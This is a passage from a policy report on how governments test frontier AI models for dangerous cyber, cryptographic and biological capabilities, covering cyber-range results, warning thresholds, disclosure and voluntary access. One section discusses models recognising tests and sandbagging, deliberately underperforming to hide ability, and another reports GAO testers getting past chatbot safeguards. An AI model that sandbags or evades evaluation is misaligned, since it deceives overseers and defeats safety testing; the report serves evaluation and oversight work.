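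This was partly foreseeable from the step counts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, but the older Opus 4.6, the next best model, was already getting halfway, with 16.

Anthropic later supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete. The table shows the institute's published counts for these ranges and for a harder one, Zero Energy. The intervals, calculated from the counts using Wilson's standard method, show which success rates are reasonably consistent with each result.

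| Model | Range | Successful attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

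The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, though the first version got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range rather than on the industrial ones.

Ten attempts can also be too few to reveal an ability at all. A model that succeeds in 11% of attempts would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 31% of the time, and testers might wrongly report that it couldn't do the attack.

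### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weaknesses planted for the model to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model had a connection to the network but no login, and it had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department.

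GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in September, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models carried out experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

The range was easier than its designers intended. A fault in the router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the test shows what they could do after getting a foothold but is much weaker evidence of whether they could get one. UK AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, so the comparison between models is still mostly valid.

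The network had automatic protection but no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

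Irregular, a private evaluator, found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in its tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite", so the tests can still measure some further improvement. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not show how close a model is to solving an Elite challenge.

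### How far below danger the warning must come

Suppose officials decide that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. They can't wait for a score of eight hours, because models may pass that level between tests. They need a lower warning line. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the line on the day of a test, and capability then grows until the next one. If testers run the test every *t* months and the task length doubles every *d* months, the growth between tests is

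2^(*t*/*d*).

With a test every six months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests. The warning line for an 8-hour threshold must therefore be at 8 ÷ 2.4, or about 3.3 hours.

That leaves no time to act on the warning. If software makers need three months to repair flaws, officials have to allow for nine months of growth, a factor of 3.8, which lowers the warning line to about 2.1 hours. The table shows how many times lower than the danger line the warning line must be in several cases. The last row assumes a doubling time half as long as UK AISI's February estimate.

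| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 6 months, with 3 months to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.35 months | 2.4 | 5.9 | 14.2 |

An outdated trend can make the warning useless. Officials who relied on the November 2025 estimate would have set the warning line at about 4.8 hours. If capability was actually doubling every 4.7 months, a model just below that line could have had a successor at about 11.5 hours by the next test, well past the danger line, without triggering a warning.

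Testing twice as often makes up for a trend that is twice as fast, as the table shows. It doesn't help against a large jump from one model to the next, because there is no intermediate model to test. Testers can catch such a jump only by examining each new model before its release, and again when the developer changes it substantially, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The timing of these releases and changes is hard to predict.

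A bigger margin would catch more surprises but cause more false alarms. With a margin of 14.2, the warning would sound at 34 minutes. Many models might already be past that, and officials would soon start ignoring the warnings.

The danger line is also partly a guess. UK AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would translate to real systems with active defenders. A model that can complete eight-hour tasks might be able to rob a small company but not disrupt a power grid. Officials can use the calculation to set the distance between the two lines, but they still have to decide which attack they fear and what task length it corresponds to.

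Cost is unlikely to limit how often testers repeat a test. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Building the test is a bigger obstacle because it took five months. If the task length that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it would have slightly more than doubled in that time, so a range that is only just too hard when work begins may be too easy when it is ready.

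### Why scores may be too low

The safety margin also has to allow for abilities that testers fail to draw out. UK AISI limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without this cap, models succeed so often on the short tasks that the institute can't calculate a task length. But the cap also makes the latest models look weaker than they are. In its cyber ranges, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

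Attackers can also use better software around the model, or step in when it gets stuck. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI accepts that either could improve the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different prompts.

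If a skilled attacker could get a model to complete tasks twice as long as the testers measured, the margin would have to double. With tests every six months and a 4.7-month doubling time, the margin would rise from 2.4 to 4.8, and the warning line in the example would fall to about 1.7 hours.

Further training can add abilities after release, especially if anyone can download the weights. In 2025, before publishing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. The training for attacks had the model practise solving hacking puzzles with programming tools. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level in both fields. This finding contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss.

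Testing an open-weight model after further training is much better than testing it as released, because an attacker could also train it further. But OpenAI's test covers only the methods and budget it used in 2025. Someone may later find a better training method, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. A government tester would also need considerable computing power and expertise to repeat the exercise for every important model.

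Sometimes testers can't settle on one score. METR gave three values for the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and it didn't consider them robust. If the threshold for a warning fell between the lowest and highest values, whether officials acted would depend on which one they used. Officials should agree in advance which value to use, or act on the highest when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

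Models may also recognise that they are in a test, easily so if it uses invented companies or networks without real users. They might then behave more cautiously than they would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, a low score would look like a lack of ability. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of this, make the test more realistic, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. These checks can catch some cases, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model was trying.

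Low scores are less trustworthy than high ones because a model can sandbag, which means deliberately failing at tasks it can do. A successful network break-in shows real ability, provided the scoring works and testers have ruled out cheating. The Zero Energy successes are therefore stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than any failure would be that it is safe.

### What the forecasts missed in 2026

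OpenAI's ratings gave the company some warning. In February 2026 it launched its first model with a "High" cyber rating, which it had assigned as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out a rating of "Critical", its highest, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

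The seven months between the ratings gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to get round its rules on cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a benefit, though an attacker can still make many requests. The High rating came with no date for the next level, so outsiders could not have used it to plan.

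According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, UK AISI's result supports the Critical rating. This independent confirmation came three months after OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating, when the model was already on sale. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. The government may have warned some organisations privately before then, but everyone else saw the results only once they could already use the model, though only with its safeguards on.

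Testers had foreseen the direction of progress, but not its speed. They knew that cyber abilities were growing quickly, and Opus 4.6 had already completed half of The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview still exceeded both of UK AISI's trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That result gives reason to doubt that Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI, but little reason to doubt the jump in capabilities, because GPT-5.5 exceeded the trends too. UK AISI ranks the two models' gains among the largest it has seen since it began testing.

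UK AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected a model to pass until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

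UK AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, according to Thesis9. A single low forecast could be due to chance, but random errors would make some forecasts too high and others too low. If forecasts of progress are consistently too low, officials should assume that the next one will be too and set a wider margin. UK AISI sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

### What would count as a successful warning

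The tests detected these abilities before the public could use the models. In response, Anthropic delayed Mythos and gave software defenders a head start, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. Such detection protects people only while the developer controls the model. A fuller warning would also give hospitals and power companies enough time to prepare before attackers can use a similar model without restrictions.

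UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. If the same gap applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. British officials have also said that comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An organisation that first learned of the danger on 1 December would have one to four months to prepare, or less if somebody stole a leading model or bypassed its safeguards.

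The NCSC published its advice the same day as the Zero Energy results. It told organisations to repair flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take old equipment offline if they can't update or monitor it. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. Four months may be enough for a bank with a large security staff but not for a rural hospital with outdated equipment.

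If no attacks occurred, that would be poor evidence that the warning had worked, because defenders might have prevented them or the danger might have been smaller than testers thought. It would be fairer to judge the warning by what testers predicted and what defenders did in time. Before each test, UK AISI could publish the probability that a model will pass by a given date, so that outsiders could count false alarms as well as surprises. It could also run Zero Energy on each leading open-weight model. When one passed, the government could check how many hospitals had already followed the NCSC's advice.

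## Can tests find a capability nobody was looking for?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to design medicines. Its software proposed molecules, predicted how toxic each would be and steered away from the poisonous ones. Then a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to discuss how somebody might misuse its technology, a question its researchers had barely considered. They reversed the goal so that the software favored toxic molecules. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that in under six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. These included the nerve agent VX, which was not in the training data, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

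The researchers made none of these molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions, and a poisoner would still have to make the chemicals. But no existing list would have led a government tester to this software. Lists of controlled chemicals name substances, and many of these molecules were new. Later AI laws and orders concentrate on very large models, whereas this model ran on the company's own server. The software had this ability from the start, but the researchers noticed it only because a conference organiser asked.

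Government testers start with a threat model and choose tasks to fit it, so they learn little about abilities that the threat model leaves out. They also usually need to know the right answers to grade a model's work, which isn't possible when the task is to discover something new.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

American officials faced such a discovery in late 2026. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the affected systems. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, and members of Trump's task force repeated this the next day.

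Some related discoveries are public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The reduced version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of ten. Neither attack affects systems in use.

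On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because future quantum computers could break older methods. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for the research, which was part of its work to evaluate its models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. The attacks in the papers are theoretical, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* says they would still need a "galaxy-sized quantum computer".

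The NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to a US official cited in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official declined to say which companies had made it. The agency's guidance offers a few clues. In it, the NSA leaves the lattice standards unchanged but tells operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to remove several other methods, including some that secure websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anybody has broken those methods, and that none of them were approved for such networks anyway.

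The companies told the government themselves, but nobody has published the date. Anthropic shared its lattice results with officials before 30 November. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic "in recent weeks" to suspend their cryptography research, as summarised in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied the report, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). If the report is right, officials knew enough to worry some time before they warned the public.

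More than four months before the NSA's warning, a public test showed that models were good at code-breaking, though it could not show which cipher in daily use would turn out to be weak. On 20 July, researchers from Anthropic and four universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the next.

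The government was already replacing old cryptography, but mainly because of the danger from future quantum computers (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which sets deadlines for the change. The NSA's classified benchmark may include code-breaking, since the order behind it covers cyber capabilities, but outsiders can't check.

Encryption needs an unusually early warning because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once somebody finds a way to decrypt them. Under the June order, agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys. If an agency sends a message under the old method just before that deadline, and the message must stay secret for ten years, the old method has to remain secure until 2040. In 2026, the agency would therefore need about 14 years' warning. A test that detects the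 ability in a finished model comes too late to protect messages that spies have already copied.

### Computing thresholds as a crude screen

The simplest way to search for unknown capabilities is to examine most closely the models that took the most computing power to train. Officials need only assume that a much larger training run may produce abilities that earlier models lacked, so they don't have to guess what the danger is.

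A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold in Biden's old order and well above the European one. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold.

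But screening models by the computing power used to train them doesn't show testers which capabilities to look for, and it would have missed the software in the Urbina study. It also leaves out the computing power people use after training. Anthropic spent about $100,000 running Mythos Preview for each of the two attacks it published in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. A tester who had spent $100 on the same model might have found nothing. Computing thresholds can help officials decide which models to search first, but they can't rule out dangerous capabilities in models below the threshold.

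### Predicting abilities from general scores

Researchers can also try to predict a model's performance on a hard task from its scores on easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed a method for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying numbers explained most of the differences between them. A model that is good at one kind of reasoning is usually good at others. They then fitted a curve that relates this general ability, *S*, to the chance of success on a harder task:

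*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *βS*)),

where *α* and *β* depend on the task. The curve is S-shaped, so performance rises slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose models with a general ability of 1, 2 and 3 solve 2%, 5% and 12% of a set of code-breaking problems. These scores look unimpressive, but the curve that fits them predicts about 70% for a model with an ability of 6. Using this approach, the researchers predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler tests.

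Such a forecast can show that a leap only looked sudden. But testers need scores on the harder task to fit the curve, so somebody must already have thought of the task. CryptanalysisBench supplied the first suitable scores for code-breaking in July 2026.

The general scores can still suggest where to look. The joint statement of 2 December linked the danger to models' success with unsolved problems in mathematics, which cryptography depends on. Testers who saw models improving at mathematics could have listed the security systems that rely on hard mathematics and started checking them. They could also investigate any model that does much better on a task than its general ability predicts, because it may have a specialised skill that the usual benchmarks miss.

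### Using one model to search another

People can think of only so many tasks, so some researchers have automated the writing of them. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one AI model, called the scientist, to generate tasks for another. The scientist writes a task and a way to score it, and the second model attempts it several times. The program keeps tasks that differ enough from earlier ones and gives them to the scientist, which uses them to generate more. Finally, the program groups similar tasks so that people can read a summary.

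This method produced thousands of tasks with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and revealed dozens of broader areas of strength or weakness. People who checked a sample of the automatic scores mostly agreed with them. The method can try far more tasks than a human team, but its findings have mostly concerned ordinary skills and surprising failures, not dangers to national security. The scientist also has to recognise success, which is easy if the task is to recover a secret key but much harder if it is to design a new material.

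An automated search can also miss an ability if it accepts a model's first answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview for a better attack on AES, it first answered that further improvement was impossible. A researcher encouraged it to look for new ideas, and it found the attack over the next three days with only three further substantial prompts. In the HAWK project, one copy of the model rejected the central idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

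Anthropic spent $100,000 on each attack. Spending that much on each of 200 possible weaknesses would cost $20 million, more than CAISI's funding for the year. A government would therefore have to run a cheap search first and then spend heavily on a few promising leads. According to Cornelißen, the NSA has used AI to check cryptographic standards for months, but it keeps the results secret.

### Letting experts explore

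The discoveries in this section came mostly from experts who had time to follow their curiosity. In open-ended probing, experts pick something people rely on, such as a cipher or a safety check, and explore whether the model can undermine it, whereas ordinary red-teaming starts from a list of forbidden outcomes.

Microsoft researchers found one such capability when they tested the safeguards on synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The researchers tested whether AI protein-design tools could change a toxin's sequence enough to evade this check while keeping the toxin's shape. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that the screening software missed many of the redesigned proteins. The researchers told the software's makers privately,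 and after repairs it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study shows that experts can find and mostly repair such a gap before any known attack, but it doesn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been toxic, because nobody produced them.

Testers may not need experts in the exact subject. The Anthropic researcher who worked on HAWK had studied theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and he mostly managed the project. The model found the attack in 60 hours, after human specialists had examined HAWK for more than two years. If specialists aren't needed, open-ended search is easier to staff for both testers and attackers.

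The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can say when a search is complete. If ten experts spend a month with a model and find nothing, the model may be harmless, or the experts may have asked the wrong questions. Governments can reduce the risk of missing something by choosing experts with varied backgrounds and publishing which subjects the experts covered, even if the findings stay secret.

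### Biological design tools

Most of these methods assume that testers can question a model in ordinary language. But biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new sequences, so testers can't give them the Virology Capabilities Test or see whether they refuse a dangerous request.

One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with open weights in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That would have been well above the special threshold for biological models in Biden's order, but is below the European threshold for general models. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other animals out of the training data, which lowers the risk but doesn't stop others from training the model further.

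In 2025 researchers used models from Evo, a family of biological design tools, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses don't infect people and may help doctors treat infections. Testing a chatbot on virology questions would not have revealed that a design tool could do this, even if the chatbot had answered every question correctly.

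Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* that testers should draw on biologists' long experience with dangerous research. Before a model's release, testers would look mainly for capabilities that could lead to a large outbreak, such as helping to make a disease spread more easily. This would not affect most design tools, since most can't contribute to a pandemic.

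The approach gives testers a much better starting point than a question set for chatbots, but it still starts with a list that biologists compiled from dangers they already understood. Testing the designs is also difficult. A computer can check whether a cipher attack recovers the key, but only a laboratory can confirm what a new biological sequence does, and making a dangerous one to find out would create the hazard that testers want to prevent. Testers therefore have to use harmless substitutes or compare the tool's predictions with published experiments.

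### The false-alarm problem

A broad search produces many leads, and most of them will be harmless. Suppose that it flags 200 possible capabilities, of which 2 are serious. Testers then apply a screen that is right 90% of the time, both for serious cases and for harmless ones. On average, it will raise

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alarms and 198 × 0.1 = 19.8 false ones.

The screen would raise about 22 alarms, of which about 2 would be real. Officials who acted on every alarm would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, even though the screen is 90% accurate. They might delay useful models or frighten the public.

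A second stage of review can remove most false alarms, but it can also dismiss a correct alarm. The table shows the average results for three designs, assuming the two stages make their mistakes independently.

| Design | Final alarms | Real ones | Chance of missing at least one serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, right 90% of the time | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Two stages, each right 90% of the time | 3.6 | 1.6 | 34% |
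| First stage catches 99% of serious cases but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones; second catches 99% and wrongly passes 5% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 4% |

Adding a second stage of the same quality cuts the alarms to about four but nearly doubles the chance of missing something serious. The third design does much better because its first stage flags doubtful cases too, but this means reviewers get about 42 cases instead of 22.

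Checking these findings can be slow. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct, according to The Hacker News. At that rate, 22 cases would take one person about three and a half years, and 42 would take about seven. The model found the attack in three days, so better models may produce findings faster than governments can hire people to check them.

Reviewers first have to check whether the finding is true, using a different method from the one that produced it. If the same AI model searches and reviews, it may make the same mistake twice, which would make the table's figures too optimistic. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, warns that models are much better at producing convincing but misleading results than real ones. Its author considers the HAWK attack easy to check, because anyone can run the code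 on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it only makes an impractical attack faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a claim, but someone still has to check that it proves the right claim.

A true finding may still be harmless, so reviewers also have to estimate how much risk it adds. Anthropic's lattice papers are important mathematics, but by this standard they pose no present danger. Reviewers need a deadline, since an attacker may find the same weakness before the review ends.

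Rumours can spread quickly if nobody credible gives an early answer. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA system. Four days later an app developer posted that a laboratory had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. WSOC-TV reported that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of academic cryptographers, had added to the speculation by putting up a web page for a "forthcoming statement". Anthropic's papers turned out not to concern RSA.

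The NSA's guidance is also somewhat reassuring. The agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which would be strange advice if it thought somebody had broken RSA altogether. But most people worried about their bank accounts wouldn't know how to interpret this, so part of a reviewer's job is to tell the public plainly what a finding does not affect.

### Coordinated disclosure

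Once reviewers confirm a danger, the people who can fix it need to hear about it before attackers do. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a system for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. Someone who finds a worrying capability, for example at an AI company, a government or a university, would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

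Disclosure is useful for unexpected capabilities because a finder doesn't have to fit the report into an existing category. For example, the Urbina team could have reported its toxic molecules even though no AI threshold covered them. But someone still has to find the capability first, and a company may not report it if it expects a report to delay its product. A coordinator also needs experts who can tell a serious report from the many false alarms.

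Parts of the 2026 response followed this pattern without a formal system. HAWK's designers helped verify the July attack, and the cryptographers' review group examined the lattice papers before publication. The NSA seems to have acted as coordinator for the undisclosed weaknesses. It took part in a calm joint statement and issued a more urgent one of its own, which CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported as calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both statements can be true, since a weakness may threaten secrets over ten years without putting bank accounts at immediate risk.

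The reported request to pause research is harder to judge. According to Cornelißen, the NSA wanted a small, separate team to do any further work, in close coordination with the agency. This would reduce the number of people who could leak an attack, and AI companies have had enough security failures to make theft a reasonable worry. But it would also leave fewer people looking for weaknesses, while foreign laboratories could continue their research. The NSA would also have the same conflict of interest over ciphers that it has over software flaws, because it both makes and breaks codes.

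Other defenders have received little information they can use. A bank that reads the December statements learns that it should hurry, but not which systems to replace first. A coordinator could privately alert the maintainers of the affected software, give them time to fix it, and then publish the details on a preset date.

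## Does voluntary access reach the right models soon enough?

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch because OpenAI provided the model, and American officials learned of the cryptographic discoveries because companies told them. Under Trump's June order, developers remain free to withhold both models and discoveries. Supporters and critics of voluntary access disagree about whether a government can rely on developers' goodwill.

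Supporters expect voluntary terms to bring fuller cooperation and faster tests. A willing company can lend engineers to help testers set up the model, whereas a compelled one may send lawyers and supply only the legal minimum. Developers seem to object less to testing than to what officials do with the results. According to teiss, OpenAI's Sam Altman said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related case for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He calls the companies' September accord with the White House a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open.

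Critics reply that the developer who most needs testing can decline. A high participation rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose companies finish 20 leading models in a year, two of them dangerous. If they submit all 18 ordinary models and one dangerous one, the government tests 95% of the models but only half of the dangerous ones.

No public case fits that pattern yet. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves drew attention to their most dangerous models, but they may not have felt free to do otherwise. In June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees officials were approving access "customer by customer". The companies' cooperation since then is weak evidence of what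 they would do if they could refuse without consequences.

### Which developers take part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI. Meta was the main American company that did not sign when its rivals did in May. A Meta spokesman said in June that the company expected to sign soon, according to The Next Web (2026), but it is unclear whether it did. In August, Meta attended the White House briefing on the June order's separate framework. The companies there accepted the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

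A company can accept an arrangement without submitting a particular model. The NSA's Tim Kosiba would not say which companies were cooperating, and the government publishes no list of the models it has tested before release. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even the simple participation rate in the example above.

The framework may leave gaps. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but sources told Axios that it doesn't clearly define which abilities or risks qualify. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

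Foreign developers have further reasons to stay away. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's own country. Some may prefer other arrangements, such as the "Paris call for AI safety and security", under which ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, agreed in November to permit some independent testing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

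Chinese open-weight models are the largest gap in voluntary access. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) that asks the White House to let the centre keep publishing. Both models were already public, so CAISI could warn defenders, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

Compulsory testing in the United States would not close this gap, because a developer in Beijing could ignore the law and publish its model's weights. Early tests of leading American models provide the best available warning, though an indirect one, of what attackers may be able to download some months later.

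Testers don't need a developer's consent once a product is on sale. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. With less than 12 hours of testing on each product, they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information useful for planning an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. Such tests can expose weak safeguards, but they come too late to inform the decision to release.

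### What has to fit into 30 days

The June order caps early access at 30 days, so a developer could offer a week. The table gives one possible timetable for the full 30 days, with an illustrative number of days for each step.

| Step | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agree on terms and move the model into a secure environment | 3 |
| Set-up | Connect the tools, check containment and reproduce a known score | 4 |
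| Elicitation | Try different prompts, tools and amounts of computing time | 8 |
| Repeated runs | Run the final tests often enough to estimate a success rate | 4 |
| Review | Read transcripts, look for cheating and check surprising results | 7 |
| Decision | Consult the other officials and tell the developer | 4 |

This timetable has no slack. If the developer sent a changed model on day 20, the testers would have to repeat the last three steps, which take 15 days, and would finish on day 35. They would need longer if the new version required different prompts or tools.

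Companies were told at the August briefing that they should submit models as close to release as possible. Officials are then more likely to test the version the public gets. But if they find a serious problem, the developer will have little time to fix the model and may already have promised it to customers. Testers could spend most of the testing period on an early version and keep the last ten days for the final one.

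Published tests suggest that a month is enough to run existing automated cyber tests. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days and published the results 18 days later. Eleven attempts by GPT-6 Astra, at the median time of 42.6 hours each, would take almost 20 days in sequence but about two days in parallel. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment at most 37 days after Z.ai released the model. The GAO published its report on 18 November, months after its tests, but publication dates are a poor guide to how quickly testers could warn officials privately.

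Other work takes too long to fit into the access period. UK AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy test, so testers have to start building a test like that before they get a new model. Participants in the Boston biology trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Two researchers took nearly a month to check the AES attack, so one difficult finding could use up the whole period.

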